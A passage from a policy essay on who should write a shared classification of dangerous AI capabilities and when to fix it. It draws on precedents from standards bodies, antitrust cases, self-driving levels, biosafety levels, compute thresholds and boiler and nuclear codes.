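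- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would also rely on independent organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards.

All three would create a need for a classification. A regulator that can block dangerous models has to decide what counts as dangerous, and independent checkers need criteria to check against. FRONTIER leaves the most room for an outside standard because it sets none of its own. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell had also proposed mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

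Legislation might not be quicker than a committee. Hashim and colleagues call timing the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. That wait is as long as ISO's fastest track, and Congress would have to pass the bill first.

#### When governments work in secret

A government body can develop a standard very openly. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to submit a new encryption method. It published the candidates in August 1998, and cryptographers spent about two years publicly trying to break one another's designs. In October 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians. Banks and browsers around the world now use it, and ISO and IEC later included it in one of their own standards.

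In 2006 NIST published a random-number generator that the National Security Agency had helped to design. Cryptographers soon showed that whoever chose its constants could have built in a back door. NIST withdrew its support after leaked documents in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that it had one. ISO and IEC had included the generator in a standard, so their procedure had not caught the problem either. Other countries would remember this if American intelligence agencies helped to write an AI hazard scale.

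The White House finished its own framework for testing advanced AI models in August 2026 but has so far kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) noted in October that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered. A company cannot sensibly adopt such a document by reference, because nobody reading its policy could look up what the company had promised.

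### Starting in industry and finishing at ISO

Pistillo would use two of these bodies in turn. AI companies would first agree on a list of precursory capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, starting with those they already accept. A standards body would then bring in academics, governments and others to correct and complete the list. Pistillo prefers an international body, since separate national standards might conflict.

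The reply to the objection that ISO is too slow is that companies could use the first version while the committee worked on the second. Pistillo's precedent is the Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT), which measures how much work a computer server does for the electricity it uses.

The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted a fair test of servers for its Energy Star label, which marks energy-efficient products. At its request, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, a consortium whose members include the big server makers, developed a tool called SERT. The consortium released SERT in 2013, and the agency began requiring it that year. In 2020, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 21836, a standard based on SERT's method.

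SERT gives a server a series of small jobs and measures the power it draws at different loads. This produces separate efficiency scores for the processor, memory and storage, which the second version of the tool combines into one:

overall score = processor^0.65 × memory^0.30 × storage^0.05

The exponents are the weights given to each part. If the processor score doubles and the others stay the same, the overall score is multiplied by 2^0.65, a rise of about 57%. Doubling the storage score raises it by less than 4%. The weights reflect a judgement about what matters in a typical server, and people who run large storage systems could reasonably want different ones. But everyone who uses the tool applies the same weights, so their scores are comparable.

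The consortium wrote the test and let others set the passing scores. EU law requires an ordinary server with two processors to score at least 9.5. Energy Star's 2019 rules set the minimum at 13 for a two-processor rack server. Regulators with different aims could therefore use the same measurement, and AI companies could do the same with a shared classification.

SERT supports the two-stage route, but it had advantages that an AI taxonomy would lack. Engineers can measure electricity with a meter, whereas AI testers still disagree about what to measure. The Environmental Protection Agency also wanted the result and had a popular label to attach it to, while no government has made a comparable request to the Frontier Model Forum. The second stage came seven years after the first. The first version of an AI taxonomy could be the only version for that long, so its drafters should not leave the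 difficult questions for ISO.

ISO and IEC can adopt a finished text more quickly through their joint committee for information technology, which lets approved outside organisations skip the earlier stages and submit a specification for the enquiry vote. SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, became ISO/IEC 5962 this way in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum would first have to win approval as a submitter, and the vote would still test whether countries outside the United States accepted its work.

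| Author | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Usually about three years, less for a specification | Broad, but weak on unreleased models | Strongest across borders | National bodies can join and comment, but the final text is usually for sale |
| Industry body | Probably months | Best knowledge of the models | Weak outside its members | Members decide |
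| Government | Six months in one proposal, longer if it needs a new law | Strong on weapons and security | Strong at home, weaker abroad | Ranges from public competition to secrecy |
| Industry first, then ISO | First version in months, full standard years later | Combines both | Weak at first, then stronger | Limited until the second stage |

The two-stage route looks the most practical, but the government testing institutes should help write the first version instead of waiting for the second. They know nearly as much about the models as the companies do, and they have no products to sell. ISO could then publish that version as a PAS, which would give it international standing without presenting the levels as final.

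### What a consensus procedure protects against

Dropping the rules about votes, comments and appeals for a first version would be risky, even though they are the main reason standards take so long. Two US Supreme Court cases show what can happen when someone gets around these rules.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. Hydrolevel sold a rival device with a short time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important customer. The Society published the boiler code that most American states had made law, and a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was vice-chairman of the subcommittee responsible for the part covering these devices.

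The vice-president helped draft a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay met the code. A staff member passed the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, who had helped plan the letter. The chairman drafted a reply suggesting that such a device was unsafe, and the society sent it on its letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

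The abuse happened when a competitor helped to answer a question about what the standard meant. The text of the standard had stayed the same. The Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, although it had not known about the scheme, because the chairman and vice-chairman had acted with its apparent authority. The Court reasoned that liability would encourage standards bodies to stop such abuses.

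An AI taxonomy would produce many questions of this kind. Suppose the higher of two levels covers models that can attack a network "unaided", and a startup's model succeeds only with a commercial hacking tool. If the tool were ruled not to count as aid, the model would be placed in the higher level and the startup might lose customers. Employees of the startup's competitors should not make that ruling. The body could give such questions to a panel with no connection to the companies affected, and publish each question with its answer.

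*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned abuse of a vote on a standard. Indian Head made plastic pipes for electrical wiring and wanted the National Electrical Code to permit them. An expert panel approved the change, which then needed only a majority at the 1980 annual meeting of the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the code. Steel-pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change. Allied Tube recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and employees whose work had nothing to do with electrical products. The change was defeated by 394 votes to 390.

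The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules, and its board let the result stand. But a jury found that Allied had restrained trade unreasonably and awarded $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment against Allied. It accepted that steel makers could argue that burning plastic gives off dangerous fumes, but ruled that they could not fill the meeting with people recruited to vote their way.

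American standards bodies now commonly follow rules that would have prevented this. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits them, requires a balance of interests in the voting group. For safety standards, no single interest may hold more than a third of the seats. In a group of twelve, AI developers could hold at most four seats, leaving at least eight for others such as customers, academics, government testers and the public.

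ISO's procedure has also been vulnerable. During the first OOXML vote, companies with links to Microsoft joined the Swedish committee shortly before it decided the country's position. Sweden's standards body annulled the committee's vote after finding that one participant had voted more than once. A few AI companies could easily outnumber everyone else on a small country's committee, and an unfair national decision makes the international vote less fair.

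### Would the largest companies control it?

The companies with the most expertise also have the most to gain from where the boundaries are set. A developer might want a level to begin just above its current models so that it can postpone expensive safeguards. It might instead want a low boundary if it can afford the safeguards and smaller rivals cannot. 李 reports fears that the planned authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

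A company's public commitment to safety does not remove the problem. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that a draft law Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim also thought the draft might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is under existing law. If that is right, outsiders have good reason to limit even Anthropic's share of the votes.

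Excluding the companies would be worse, though, because a committee without their test results would be guessing. The companies can supply evidence and draft text without controlling the decision. If they had to explain each proposed boundary in public, and publish the supporting test results where it is safe to do so, self-interested proposals would be easier to spot.

### Could the companies break antitrust law?

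Competitors that agree on how they will treat their products risk breaking antitrust law, and both Supreme Court cases ended in liability. For AI developers, the risk depends on what they agree to. A common definition of a capability level resembles a common unit of measurement, but a promise by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic not to release any model above that level could look like an agreement to restrict supply, even if they made it for safety.

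Pistillo's proposal is mostly on the safer side of antitrust law, since each company would decide for itself what to do at each level. In 2004, Congress also reduced the risk for standards bodies. Courts must now weigh the benefits of a body's standards work against the harm to competition, and a body that notifies the authorities of its work is liable only for actual damages, not triple damages.

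To qualify, a body needs openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. A body of three companies might not qualify, which is another reason to adopt the slower procedures early. The law does not protect the companies that take part, so one that repeated Allied's conduct would still face the full penalty. Government supervision could also help, but the planned authority would start without it.

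### Who would be missing?

If three American companies drafted the standard, Chinese developers and most developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have no part in writing it. The planned authority's first round of evaluations would also leave out Meta and many open-source developers, though it might cover them later if their models became capable enough. A threshold that didn't account for these developers could leave a dangerous model unclassified because its developer had never joined.

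The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) shows that a wider group is possible. In it, nine governments and nine companies promised on 9 November 2026 to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models, supported by common technical standards. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the French developer Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. But the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or any Chinese company.

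Chinese developers may not oppose a shared classification. Pistillo notes that seventeen of them made voluntary safety commitments in 2024, including a promise to define baselines for risk. China can take part in ISO and IEC without American companies having to invite their competitors into an industry group. The two governments may still disagree on cyber or biological capabilities, because each may suspect the other of using the discussion to learn about its weaknesses.

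A classification can also apply to developers who had no part in writing it. Testers can download an open-weight model, run the agreed tasks and publish its level without the developer's permission, which they cannot do with an unreleased closed model. Open-weight developers might be missing from the committee even though their models are some of the easiest to classify.

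## Judging whether it is too early to fix the classification

If a standards body publishes capability levels too early, companies and legislators may copy its mistakes. If it waits, they will keep writing their own definitions, which may be just as wrong and won't match one another. Regulators and engineers have faced this choice with self-driving cars and biological laboratories. AI has a shorter record, but several of its thresholds and categories have already failed to last.

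### Two scales for self-driving cars

In May 2013 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, issued a preliminary policy with five levels of automation, as the Center for Automotive Research's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Overview and Comments* recounts. Eight months later SAE International, an engineering society, published a standard, J3016, with six levels.

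| What the car does | NHTSA, 2013 | SAE J3016 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the driver does everything | 0 | 0 |
| Helps with part of the driving | 1 | 1 |
| Steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road | 2 | 2 |
| Drives and watches the road, but may ask the driver to take over | 3 | 3 |
| Drives without needing the driver, in certain places or conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Drives without needing the driver, anywhere a person could | 4 | 5 |

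NHTSA's and SAE's scales roughly matched up to Level 3, which made the mismatch at the top easy to miss. In its *Autonomous Vehicles Policy Update 2016* (January 2016), NHTSA promised guidance on "fully autonomous vehicles", meaning Level 4 on its own scale. An engineer using SAE's scale could have taken Level 4 to mean a taxi that drives itself only in one city.

In its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (September 2016), NHTSA dropped its own scale and adopted SAE's definitions for clarity and consistency, noting that several definitions were in use. Some people in the industry and media had mistaken NHTSA's 2013 levels for a rival standard, or even a joint one, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*.

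The two scales coexisted for less than three years, and the duplication was easy to fix. Both of NHTSA's documents were guidance, so NHTSA had no regulation to amend and manufacturers had no approvals to renew.

SAE revised J3016 the same month and again in 2018 and 2021, but kept the six levels each time, so people who had learned them in 2014 could still use them. The 2016 edition introduced the "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is designed to work, and the 2018 edition made smaller clarifications. The 2021 edition, written with ISO, defined remote driving and clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4. ISO published it as a PAS, its provisional type of document.

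Regulators meanwhile attached duties to the levels. California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles cite J3016 and require a permit from Level 3 upwards, although NHTSA had written that it did not intend states to turn its guidance into law. Since 2021 NHTSA has ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems and a wider range of crashes involving higher-level systems. A manufacturer's duties now depend partly on whether its cars are classified as Level 2 or Level 3, so it has a reason to care about the classification.

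### When the manufacturer's intention decides the level

J3016 classifies a system by what its manufacturer designed it to do. SAE chose this approach because it saw no practical set of tests that could conclusively establish a system's level. A car that drives for an hour without help is still Level 2 if the manufacturer designed it for a driver who watches the road throughout.

In late 2020 Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that its city-driving feature, sold as part of "Full Self-Driving", was at Level 2 because the driver had to supervise it. The department accepted this, so Tesla needed no testing permit and did not have to file the reports required of permit holders. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, argued that the feature belonged at Level 4 because Tesla was developing it to drive without supervision. After software updates, videos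 of dangerous driving and federal investigations, the department told Tesla in January 2022 that it was reconsidering. The case it eventually brought was about advertising, and in December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was misleading.

Intention can also count against a manufacturer. In December 2016 Uber ran self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that they were not autonomous because an employee sat ready to take over. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars within a week. J3016 would support the state's position, since it classifies a prototype designed to drive without supervision as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it.

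The numbering had survived, but regulators had begun to use the levels for a purpose SAE had not designed them for. J3016 describes how a driver and a system divide the work of driving, which a manufacturer can know in advance. A regulator deciding which cars need closer supervision also wants to know how the cars behave.

An AI developer could likewise say that it intended a model as a coding assistant, even though it could also break into a company's network. A capability level should therefore depend on results in an agreed test, whatever the developer intended. A committee without such a test may be tempted to rely on the developer's intention, as SAE did.

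### Biosafety levels and the organisms they were tied to

Laboratories use two four-part scales for biological hazards. Risk groups classify organisms, from those unlikely to cause disease (Group 1) to those that cause serious disease, spread easily and usually have no effective treatment (Group 4). Biosafety levels classify laboratories by their construction, equipment and working practices. The World Health Organization's 2004 laboratory manual paired the two scales in a table, Group 1 with Level 1 and so on, but warned that this did not make them equivalent.

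Many people equated risk groups with biosafety levels anyway. In the 2020 edition the WHO called this a misconception, because the risk also depends on the procedure and the skill of the staff. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis, for example, is in Group 3. Growing it in a laboratory produces large numbers of bacteria that can get into the air, but examining a patient's sputum under a microscope is much less risky. A rural clinic that matched its laboratory to the organism would need expensive Level 3 rooms for sputum microscopy, which needs little more than good ventilation. The WHO's 2012 manual on tuberculosis laboratories had already classified laboratories by procedure.

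The WHO's 2020 manual dropped the fixed link for all organisms. It sets core requirements for every laboratory, with "heightened control measures" and "maximum containment measures" for work that a risk assessment shows to be more dangerous. The change came sixteen years after the previous edition and needed seven supporting volumes. Every laboratory must also have someone who can assess the risk, which is harder than looking up a number.

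Other authorities kept the old system. The main American manual, also revised in 2020, still has four biosafety levels, and EU law still sets minimum containment according to the organism's group. By 2020, governments had written the levels into their rules and laboratories had built their facilities to match, so the WHO could not change those rules by revising its own manual.

Anthropic repeated part of this history in thirteen months. Its first policy, in September 2023, introduced "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on biosafety levels. A single number described both how dangerous a model was and which safeguards it needed. In October 2024 the company separated the two, defining capability thresholds for models and keeping the numbered levels for safeguards. It could make this change quickly because it only had to rewrite its own policy.

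Pistillo's taxonomy would keep the two scales separate, but the common hazard scale proposed for NIST would join them again. That could recreate the WHO's problem, because a model that advises the public may need different safeguards from the same model used in a closed laboratory.

### Training compute as a dividing line

Legislators who wanted a simple measure of AI capability chose the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Senate Bill 53 uses 10^26. The California total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Orrick warns that more models could exceed the threshold as computing gets cheaper,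 which would bring more developers under the law.

The opposite has happened too. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the state of the art, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to a forum post about the news, the figure covers reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

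This can happen because training methods improve. If an ability takes 10^26 operations to train today and methods become three times as efficient each year, it will take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. A few weeks later it will fall below the European line as well. Each unchanged line will then correspond to a more capable model than it did when legislators drew it.

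Anthropic probably remains a "frontier developer" under California law, because training one model with more than 10^26 operations is enough. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having exceeded that threshold. But a company that trained only models like the smaller Claudes could come close to the leaders in capability without the law applying to it.

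Outsiders had not noticed the problem because they could not see the figures. Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks some of them are below 10^26. In the same week, on 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations would burden small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks put the threshold about 100 times below the leading models. Most of the year's Claude models are less than ten times above it. Sacks may still be right about the cost to small companies, but the threshold is closer to the leading models than he assumed.

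California has a procedure for noticing such changes. Its Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the law's definitions (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

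Compute does well on the first two because a company plans its training run in advance and can count the operations, but Nesov's estimate shows that it does poorly on the third. Outsiders with access to a model can test whether it reaches a capability threshold, but nobody knows the result before training.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another measure, pretraining loss, which describes how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss can also be expressed as "perplexity". A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower figure. Under his proposal, each company could adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

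Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model much better at cyber-attacks without changing its pretraining loss.

### Companies keep redrawing their own categories

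Companies have changed which dangers they track as well as where they put the thresholds. OpenAI's first policy, in December 2023, tracked cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" overall because of persuasion, the only category in which the model scored above "low". In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list and said it would handle the problem through its rules on how people may use its models. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

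OpenAI and Google DeepMind might both have had good reasons. OpenAI's new criteria required tracked risks to be, among other things, measurable, severe, and either sudden or irreversible. A slow change in public opinion might not meet those criteria but still worry another company. A committee that fixed its categories in 2024 would probably have included persuasion, since OpenAI tracked it then, but a committee that copied OpenAI's policy in the summer of 2025 would have left it out shortly before Google DeepMind added it.

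Anthropic's thresholds changed several times in less than three years.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | First policy, with a threshold for early signs that a model could copy itself and survive unaided |
| October 2024 | Turned autonomy into a checkpoint for further testing, and added a threshold for automating AI research |
| March 2025 | Split the research threshold in two, and added one for helping state weapons programmes |
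| February 2026 | Rewrote the policy, separating its own commitments from recommendations to the industry |
| April 2026 | Clarified what it meant by doubling the pace of AI progress |
| May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

A committee might have caught the April 2026 ambiguity while drafting. But the October 2024 changes reflected a different view of which abilities were dangerous, and a committee would also have had to learn which abilities those were. A standard published in early 2024 would have made self-replication a main threshold just as Anthropic was losing confidence in it.

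Even a stable definition is little use if the company can no longer tell whether a model meets it. The February 2026 commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* agreed with Anthropic's decision on which safeguards Opus 4.6 needed. But it said the process behind the decision was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for the next major model.

Test scores can become outdated faster than policies. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. Leading models scored under 1%, while people could solve every environment. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. If a committee had set level boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75% in March, the model would have passed two of them by November on the standard setup and all three on the adapted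 one.

Models were becoming too capable for ARC-AGI-3, as they had become for the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, though it was not a bad test. A committee can define the ability in words and list the tests separately, so that its levels are not tied to a test like this.

### The case for waiting

The main objection to the 2025 proposal, which Pistillo sets out fairly, is that researchers understand AI capabilities poorly and the capabilities change quickly, so a taxonomy would be inaccurate and incomplete. Experts might also never agree on which abilities lead to catastrophe. Improving a phrase that companies already use, such as OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance", could be more productive than breaking the ability behind it into parts.

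Some evidence supports the objection. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusually good access to the company, found that much of the confidential evidence on whether AI was speeding up research had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. If people with this much access are unsure what the evidence means, a committee with less access would struggle to define a capability level precisely.

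Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals like those of the Celsius scale, so a ten-point gain on a test may represent a small improvement at one end of the scale and a large one at the other. This is a strong argument against levels presented as evenly spaced, but a weaker one against an ordered list, which only has to rank "takes over a defended network" above "breaks into a single machine".

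The drafters of the EU's code of practice also tried to agree on a common scale. In the second draft, as Pistillo quotes it, they asked companies to define their risk tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale" where possible. In the final code, they left each company to define its own tiers.

NIST was more optimistic about part of the problem. Its 2024 plan for AI standards listed "measurement methods and metrics" among the topics "urgently needed and ready for standardization". Pistillo argues that a taxonomy of precursory capabilities could belong in that category. That reading seems generous, because NIST's example was shared practices for testing and evaluation. A committee can agree on how many attempts to give a model at a test without agreeing on which capabilities are dangerous.

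After sorting topics, NIST began a pilot project in 2025 to write "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can take over. Testing and evaluation are among the subjects. This fits the more cautious reading of NIST's plan, in which testing methods are standardized before capability levels.

### The case for acting now

Pistillo replies that companies and governments can start with a partial consensus. The members of the Frontier Model Forum already have much the same threshold for a model's ability to help novices make biological weapons. They can write that threshold down before they agree on one for manipulation.

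Separate definitions also become harder to merge as more people depend on them. NHTSA could drop its levels after three years because almost nothing depended on them, while American engineers still use two systems for explosive gas. AI law may also end up with separate definitions that are hard to merge. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that a Michigan bill ignores training compute and covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on one model. It says compliance would become more complicated if five or ten more states wrote their own definitions, and recommends that they all follow the same national and international standards. California's annual review must already consider widely accepted standards, but none exists for dangerous capabilities.

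Ziosi and colleagues add that new fields often begin with in-house practices and terms, and benefit from moving towards shared ones. This is true of most industries, but it does not show when a field should move.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, calls this choice an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while acting late may leave society exposed to serious risks. The report presents Senate Bill 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, since the law makes companies disclose evidence that later rules can use.

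### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement is about the cost of correcting a mistake. Let R be the cost of redrawing a category after publication, and D the yearly cost of having several incompatible definitions. Suppose a category published now has a 60% chance of having to be redrawn, and waiting two years would reduce this to 20%. Waiting then saves 0.4 × R on average and costs 2 × D, so publishing now is better if R is less than five times D.

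The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the two sides can disagree without either being wrong about AI. People who want to wait imagine a category that laws, contracts and buildings depend on, like a biosafety level, so they assume R is large, while people who want to act imagine states and companies drifting further apart, so they assume D is large and growing.

A standards body has some control over R. It can label a category provisional and ask legislators not to attach duties to it yet, though NHTSA's experience suggests that some will attach them anyway. It can also keep the category separate from the safeguards, so that moving a boundary does not force every company to rebuild its security. The body therefore has options between fixing a category now and waiting, and it can choose differently for each category.

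### Signs that a category is ready

A committee needs an agreed way to measure a category before it can fix it. In its 2023 guidance for AI companies, which Pistillo quotes, the British government suggested that people with the same information should agree on whether a model has reached the threshold. This is a good test, and a committee could try it before publishing by giving several teams the same results and comparing their answers.

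The threat model, the account of who would cause harm and how, should also have stopped changing. If companies still disagree about whether a danger belongs on the list, a committee can only side with some of them against the others.

Finally, the definition should have given sensible results for several generations of models without anyone rewriting it, even if some of those models passed the threshold.

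| Category | Agreed measurement? | Stable threat model? | Has the definition survived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make known biological weapons | Partly; researchers can measure single steps | Mostly | Yes, in broad terms, since 2024 |
| Autonomous cyber-attacks | Yes for attacks on test networks | Partly; companies define the harm differently | Perhaps, but models have outgrown several tests |
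| Speeding up AI research | No | Partly | No; Anthropic has reworded it repeatedly |
| Manipulation | No | No | No; OpenAI removed it and Google DeepMind added it |

Judging by these signs, a committee could start by defining biological help to novices. It could define a few cyber abilities at the same time, provided it could replace the tests without changing the definitions. For AI research, it would do better to standardise the measurements first. Anthropic has begun to publish some in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including the share of its research that AI performs. The committee should probably wait before defining manipulation.

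The biological threshold looks stable partly because developers have had to apply it to real models. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. A standard published now would therefore come too late to warn either company. It would still help developers a year or two behind them, including those that release open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them. For abilities that no model has yet, a committee will have to publish provisional levels and expect to get some wrong.

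## Choosing which edition a policy refers to and how it is revised

A committee that expects to correct its levels will publish new editions, so a company that cites the standard must decide which edition it promises to follow. American boiler law has dealt with this question for more than a century. The international rules for transporting dangerous goods take a different approach that probably suits AI better.

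### Dated and undated references

A dated reference names one edition, and later revisions do not apply "unless the regulation is modified" (Electropedia, *dated reference*, 2013). With an undated reference, later revisions apply automatically (Electropedia, *undated reference*, 2013). The building contract that asked for the "current edition" of the wiring standard used an undated reference, while FDA's rule for medical devices uses a dated one.

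A company that uses a dated reference knows exactly what it has promised, and outsiders can check its conduct against a fixed text. But the text becomes outdated, sometimes because a document it cites has been revised. Glass for Europe, a trade association, describes a 2005 European standard for laminated glass that cites the 1998 versions of six parts of another standard. New versions of all six came out in 2011, but authorities and customers could not require tests under them because nobody had updated the 2005 standard. An AI standard that cites separate test documents could have the same problem even while its own definitions were still good.

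An undated reference stays current, but it lets whoever writes the next edition decide what everyone citing the standard must do. Legislators often may not delegate that power, because voters cannot remove a committee of engineers and nobody can read legal requirements that have not been written. Courts in several American states have ruled that a legislature cannot adopt future editions of a private code in advance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Incorporation of National Standards* therefore names the 2025 edition of the national boiler code and excludes later ones. A Kentucky Legislature markup deletes "or subsequent editions" from a citation of a boiler inspection standard and names the 2025 edition instead.

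The restriction does not apply everywhere. Since 2015, Canadian law has generally allowed federal regulators to choose between a dated reference, which the Standards Council of Canada (2018) calls "static", and one that follows the standard as it changes.

None of these limits on legislators applies to a private company, which can promise to follow a document that nobody has written yet. But its directors answer for the company's decisions and would struggle to defend a promise whose cost they could not estimate. A customer and a supplier might also disagree about who pays for any extra work a new edition requires.

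California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large AI developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the framework cited a standard without a date, a new edition could change what the framework requires even if the developer had not edited it, and the developer might then argue that it had nothing to justify.

### How the boiler code became law

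In March 1905 an old boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It shot through three floors and the roof, the building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Boilers had exploded throughout the previous century, but no state had a legal code for them, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. Massachusetts appointed a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published the state's rules in 1908.

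If every state had done the same, manufacturers would have had to build to dozens of different rules. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee to write a uniform code, and it published the first edition in spring 1915. The code grew from 114 small pages in that edition to more than 16,000 larger ones, by ASME's count, in the 2001 edition.

The code had no legal force until states adopted it. ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology* records that in 1916 the society formed a committee of representatives from states and cities that had adopted the code or were about to. In December 1919 seven chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce it, with the aim of "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". Forty-nine U.S. states and all Canadian provinces have since made parts of the code law.

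Jurisdictions have adopted different editions of the ASME boiler code. Illinois requires the 2025 edition. The Maine Office of Professional and Occupational Regulation's *Safety Codes and Standards* lists the 2023 edition. Massachusetts was using the 2021 edition for power boilers in January 2025, according to the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR 2 power boilers* (2025). Alaska was still using the 2013 edition in 2022, when it last updated its entry in the National Board's summary of boiler laws. Alberta avoids this lag by adopting rule changes as soon as ASME publishes them.

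In a text published by the South Carolina Department of Labor, Licensing and Regulation, a new boiler that conforms to the "most recent edition" of the standard counts as meeting accepted engineering standards. An undated reference gives the standards committee less power when the law treats the standard as one acceptable method rather than the only one.

### Named editions in nuclear law

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines each edition of the boiler code closely because the failure of a pressure vessel in a nuclear power plant could release radioactive material. It incorporates parts of the code by reference in 10 CFR 50.55a. ASME publishes a new edition every two years, and the NRC approves each one by name.

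NRC staff sit on ASME's committees, where they argue over drafts and see the technical case for each change. They then consult other specialists at the NRC, and the agency's managers decide whether to accept each provision. The committees sometimes approve provisions that NRC staff opposed. The NRC can then attach a condition that makes the provision stricter, or occasionally more lenient, than ASME wrote it. Since 1999, the NRC has had to identify and justify every part of an edition that it leaves out.

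The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026) shows how one regulator responded when a new edition loosened a rule. Plants can repair some pipes with mechanical clamps. ASME's 2023 edition dropped four limits on using these, including bans on clamps for the most safety-critical class of piping and for pipes wider than six inches. ASME based some of the changes on exceptions that the NRC had granted to individual plants. For the wide pipes, the NRC had granted one exception, for a discharge line that did not affect the system's ability to remove heat. The NRC replied that approving a clamp in one place is different from allowing clamps on any number of joints, and proposed restoring all four limits.

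The NRC's caution can also create unnecessary work. In the late 1990s ASME decided that people who inspect components for hidden flaws could renew their certificates every five years instead of every three. The NRC kept the three-year limit in 2002 because it had less confidence in inspectors' qualifications at the time. In 2026 it proposed accepting five years, after ASME pointed to better practical training and to experience in other industries and countries. If the five-year limit was safe all along, plants renewed certificates more often than necessary for more than two decades.

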